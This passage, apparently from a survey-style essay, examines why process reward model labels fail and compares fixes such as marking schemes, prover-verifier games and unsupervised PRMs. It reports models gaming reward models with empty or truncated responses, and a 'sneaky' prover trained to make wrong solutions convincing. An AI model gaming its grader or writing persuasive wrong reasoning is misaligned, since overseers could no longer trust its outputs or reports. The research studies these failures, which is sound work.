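If raters had accepted fluent errors, these PRMs would be expected to fail as they did, but other causes could produce the same failures. A small PRM may be unable to recognize an error that its labels mark correctly, as the gap between Qwen2.5-72B and its PRM suggests. Reinforcement learning may also produce text unlike anything in the PRM's training data.

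The labels for the single empty sentence could be entirely accurate. PRM800K's labelers would have called it neutral, and the researchers counted neutral steps as positive. A judge would find no error in it, and rollouts from it would succeed about as often as rollouts from the question alone. The sentence scores high because the labels cover whether each step is acceptable but not whether the solution is finished.

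Labels can cause PRM errors. When Zhang and colleagues changed the labels but kept the same solutions, the PRM made different mistakes. Xie and colleagues used a model to detect rollouts that had succeeded only by correcting an earlier mistake, and stopped counting these as evidence that the mistaken step was right. A PRM trained on the corrected labels had an average F1 of 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4.

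However, the bad labels in that case came from a completer that was good at repairing mistakes, not from a rater who couldn't follow the reasoning. None of the experiments described here varies how well raters can follow a trace and then trains a PRM on the resulting labels. Such an experiment could have experts and non-experts label the same steps, train one PRM on each group's labels, and compare which wrong steps each PRM accepts and which compressed steps it rejects. Because the text would be identical, any consistent difference between the PRMs would have to come from the raters.

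## Ways to make the labels more reliable

When raters can't follow a trace, a developer can give them something to check it against, make the trace easier to check, let them report that they can't follow it, or use a check that needs no rater. The first two are meant to increase *d*, which in the rater model is the difference the rater can perceive between valid and invalid reasoning. Simpler corrections, such as *LUCID*'s feedback message and CoLD's length penalty, mostly adjust the judge's strictness or the PRM's score.

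### Giving graders a solution and a marking scheme

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) measured how much extra material helps graders. They collected 435 proofs written by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for 145 competition problems, and experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the proofs with no extra material, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme that lists what earns and loses points, or with both. The table shows how far each grader's average score was above or below the experts'.

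| Grader | No material | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every grader was too generous without a reference solution or marking scheme, and the marking scheme helped more. Without either document, o3 over-scored weak proofs (0–2 points) by an average of 1.7 points. Having both raised its scores on good proofs (5–7 points) by 0.8 points. The documents therefore reduced both false acceptances and false rejections.

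Ma and colleagues also read the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without the material differed most. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error. For one Putnam problem, o3 graded the proof 7 without the material and described it as "essentially correct". With the material, it identified a key inequality that fails for some values and graded the proof 1.

Some of the improved agreement comes from giving the grader the same marking scheme the experts used. With newly generated schemes, o3's average error rose from 0.96 points to between 1.16 and 1.20. Its error with no material was 1.68, so roughly 70% of the improvement remained. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgment while grading, which may have moved their scores closer to a model's.

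ProofGrader, the best grader in the study, gives o3 both documents and combines five runs. It still over-scored 10.8% of proofs by more than a point and under-scored 12.2%. It gave too much credit to proofs that followed the marking scheme's structure but relied on a false central claim. It also marked down correct proofs for omitting trivial steps, so a marking scheme doesn't fully prevent compressed reasoning from being under-scored.

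### When the same material raises scores

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that giving graders a reference solution and marking scheme can also make them too generous. The researchers inserted errors into reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, designing each proof to lose a chosen number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs. The researchers then tested 14 graders with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. Some models count as two graders because the researchers ran them with thinking on and with it off.

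On average, the material improved agreement with the experts by 0.06 in weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more. The best grader's agreement was 0.53 without the material, and no grader reached 0.70 with it. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. The material also raised the average score that 13 of the 14 graders gave. The average across all 14 went from about 0.5 points too low to 1.5 points too high, while the typical size of their errors hardly changed (2.05 points without the material and 2.00 with it). With the material, many of these graders made fewer false rejections but more false acceptances.

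In one case, the experts gave a proof 1 point. Without the material, GPT-5 Mini gave it an average of 2.9, writing that the proof asserted an inequality "without clear derivation". With the material, it described the same step as "clear and valid" and gave the proof 7 in all 16 attempts. The researchers chose this case because the gap was unusually large, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

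Their explanation is that the marking scheme turns one judgment into several small ones. A weaker model awards the points for Hall's theorem because the proof mentions it, even if the proof applies it to a graph that the model has just marked wrong.

The way they made the proofs probably matters too. A reference solution with one altered passage still matches the reference almost everywhere, which isn't true of most proofs that models write from scratch. Ospanov and colleagues also ran two Qwen models on Ma and colleagues' proofs, and there the material had the opposite effect:

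| Grader | Proofs | Average error without material | Average error with material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Written by models | +1.98 | +1.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Altered reference solutions | +0.63 | +3.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Written by models | +1.04 | +0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Altered reference solutions | −3.40 | +1.54 |

Ma and colleagues' results are therefore probably the better guide for ordinary model output. The altered proofs may be a better guide once a developer has trained a model against such a grader, since the model could learn to imitate the expected structure without the substance.

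Asking the same grader repeatedly doesn't fix over-scoring. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same grade in all 16 attempts for most of the altered proofs, and its majority vote was still 1.4 points too generous on average. Ospanov and colleagues' method, MABGrader, has the model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then judge how well each argument holds up against the proof. This resembles the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues showed to people. MABGrader reduced Gemini's average over-scoring to 0.3 points and its typical error from 1.7 points to 1.3. But ties go to the lower grade, which makes the method stricter, and Qwen3.5-27B went from 1.8 points too generous to 1.0 too harsh. The method also requires eight arguments and 16 judgments per proof.

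All these methods need a reference solution, which a new theorem doesn't have. When a solution exists, the marking scheme may be easy to produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote Ma and colleagues' marking schemes from existing solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them good.

### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

A developer can instead change what the rater reads. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems whose answers were known. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. Training goes in rounds:

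1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. The prover receives one of two roles for each problem. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the training data and train a fresh verifier.
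4. The prover starts again from its original state and trains against the new verifier.

As the verifier learns to recognize the tricks, the helpful prover has to write solutions that a small model can tell apart from convincing fakes. The game aims for *soundness*, which means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, and *completeness*, which means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.

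To see whether this helped people, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correctness, the solutions became long and odd, and the contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve. With the game, the contractors' speed and accuracy improved from round to round. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct more often. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures, and its accuracy measure combines false acceptances with false rejections.

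The contractors also seemed to get worse at judging the sneaky solutions over successive rounds, though the researchers call this pilot study potentially flawed. If the result is real, the game also produces a model that is good at misleading people. A developer could use its output as test questions for raters.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. The prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method also depends on the verifier's size. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth, and the solutions became hard to read again when it was as large as the prover. A small verifier is also only a stand-in for a person, and Roytburg and colleagues caution that what is legible to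 a weak model may differ from what is legible to a human.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the work between two models to avoid the loss of accuracy. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer.

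| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The comparison with the original game may make the new method look better than it is, because the model in Kim and Lee's version of that game couldn't reason before writing its proof. They acknowledge that this could explain much of its poor result. They also used small, old models. They ran no human tests, so it isn't known whether people find the translations easier to judge.

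Translation also creates a new problem for labels, because the translated steps may differ from the solver's. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the same answer. A rater who marks every translated step correct has not checked the original trace, so those labels can't train a PRM to score the original. A faithful translation also keeps the solver's wrong answers, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. In those cases, the translator in the theoretical version of the game has to make a wrong answer convincing, just as a sneaky prover does. The reward used in practice penalizes especially convincing translations of wrong answers. Without a human test, it is still unclear whether translation would reduce false acceptances or hide errors that were visible in the original.

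### Letting raters say "I cannot follow this"

The simplest repair is to add a "cannot follow" option to the rating form. Unlike the "not shown" label suggested earlier, it describes the rater's understanding rather than the step. It would let raters avoid recording a guess as a judgment, which could reduce both kinds of error. Little information may be lost, since the people in Palod and colleagues' study who said they could not solve a problem did little better than chance.

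The harder question is what to do with the skipped items. Suppose raters can follow 800 of 1,000 steps, and 90% of those are correct. They can't follow the other 200, and only half of those are correct. The developer has several choices:

- **Drop the skipped steps.** The remaining data is 90% correct. A PRM that has never seen a hard step may treat it like the others and score it around 0.9, although half of such steps are wrong. Dropping them therefore risks false acceptances.
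- **Count them as incorrect.** The dataset now contains 100 false rejections. Training on it would push the model to explain itself, but also to avoid correct reasoning that these raters can't follow.
- **Send them to an expert.** This gives the best labels but costs 200 expert judgments.
- **Send a random sample to an expert.** If an expert labels 50 of the 200 and each of those labels counts four times in training, hard steps keep their proper weight in the data.

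The last option can be applied more generally. If each skipped step has a probability *q* of going to an expert, the developer weights each expert label by 1/*q*. The labels are then right on average, but noisier. In the example, the estimated share of correct hard steps would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Noise is usually preferable to a consistent error, because more expert labels reduce the noise.

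Lightman and colleagues chose the first option for the problems that PRM800K's labelers gave up on. Like a confidence cutoff, a "cannot follow" button helps only if raters recognize when they can't follow the reasoning. Some raters would also press it to save time. Test questions with known answers could detect both problems.

Another option is to grade on a finer scale, because a grader that only marks answers correct or incorrect can't rank the ones it accepts. Ma and colleagues had graders choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. A correct-or-incorrect grader chose proofs worth 2.48 points out of 7 on average, compared with 4.14 for ProofGrader, which used a finer scale, and 4.62 for the best possible choice. But ProofGrader also had a marking scheme and five runs, so this comparison doesn't show how much the scale itself helped.

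### Checks that need no rater

For some tasks, a computer can replace the rater. In a formal proof language such as Lean, a program checks that every step follows from the rules. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that in November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis, although no one could have read it all step by step.

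Formal checking almost eliminates false acceptance of invalid steps, as long as the formal statement means what people intended, which someone still has to check. Most traces are in ordinary language, though, and Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation into formal language as brittle. If a valid argument fails to translate, the checker can't accept it, which amounts to a false rejection. A bad translation may also result in a proof of something different from what the trace claimed.

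An outcome check takes much less work, because a program only compares the final answer with a known one. It rarely rejects a correct answer, but it accepts flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer and rejects a sound method when a slip at the end makes the answer wrong. It also can't check a proof. In one problem from Ma and colleagues' collection, the task is to find all pairs of positive integers with a certain property. A program can check the pairs, but not the proof that there are no others. In another, the task is only to prove that certain digits eventually exceed a given number, so there is no final answer to check.

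Many other tasks have neither kind of checker. Ospanov and colleagues give peer review of new theorems and open-ended scientific work as examples. No program can yet determine whether a treatment plan suits a patient, or whether the moral verdicts in Park and colleagues' scenarios are right. Developers depend most on raters for such tasks, but most experiments on repairing labels use mathematics.

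### Process reward models trained without labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a PRM without step labels or known answers. Their training signal comes from an existing language model, Qwen2.5-14B. They put a "+" after each step that might be correct and a "−" after the step that might contain the first error, then read off how probable the model finds those marks. If the first error is at step *j*, the score is

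$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the model's probabilities for the two marks. Say the model gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after the first step and 0.3 after the second. An error at step 2 then has a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, compared with 0.1 for an error at step 1. The PRM learns to prefer the more probable positions. The researchers score about 13 traces together, so that the model can use the earlier ones as examples.

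This removes human confusion from the labels, but the PRM inherits the base model's mistakes. If the base model rates a fluent error as plausible, the score will be higher when that error is marked correct. The marks can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In early runs, the score was sometimes very high when every trace was marked as having its error at the first step, or when none was marked as having an error, so the researchers had to add a penalty for these patterns.

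They compared the PRM with the same base model judging each trace separately, using ProcessBench:

| Problems | First error found: judge | First error found: PRM | Correct solutions passed: judge | Correct solutions passed: PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37% | 44% | 75% | 89% |
| MATH | 33% | 41% | 61% | 72% |
| OlympiadBench | 22% | 35% | 46% | 55% |
| Omni-MATH | 19% | 34% | 44% | 48% |

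The PRM did better on both measures, so it wasn't just becoming more lenient or strict. But on the hardest problems it found only a third of the first errors and flagged more than half of the correct solutions. Its average F1 was about 48, while a PRM half its size that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5.

A process reward model (PRM) trained without human labels resisted exploitation better than one trained with them. Gadetsky and colleagues trained both on the same traces, then used each as the only reward for training other models. A 7-billion-parameter math model collapsed within 50 iterations under the human-labeled PRM. Under the unsupervised PRM, it finished training and scored slightly higher than a model rewarded for correct answers. A general-purpose Qwen model eventually exploited both PRMs. It wrote empty or meaningless responses under the human-labeled one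 and stopped after a single sensible step under the unsupervised one.

Training the unsupervised PRM took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, versus 4.25 hours for the supervised one, so the extra computing costs little compared with human labeling. A developer would still need some trustworthy labels to find which errors the PRM had inherited.
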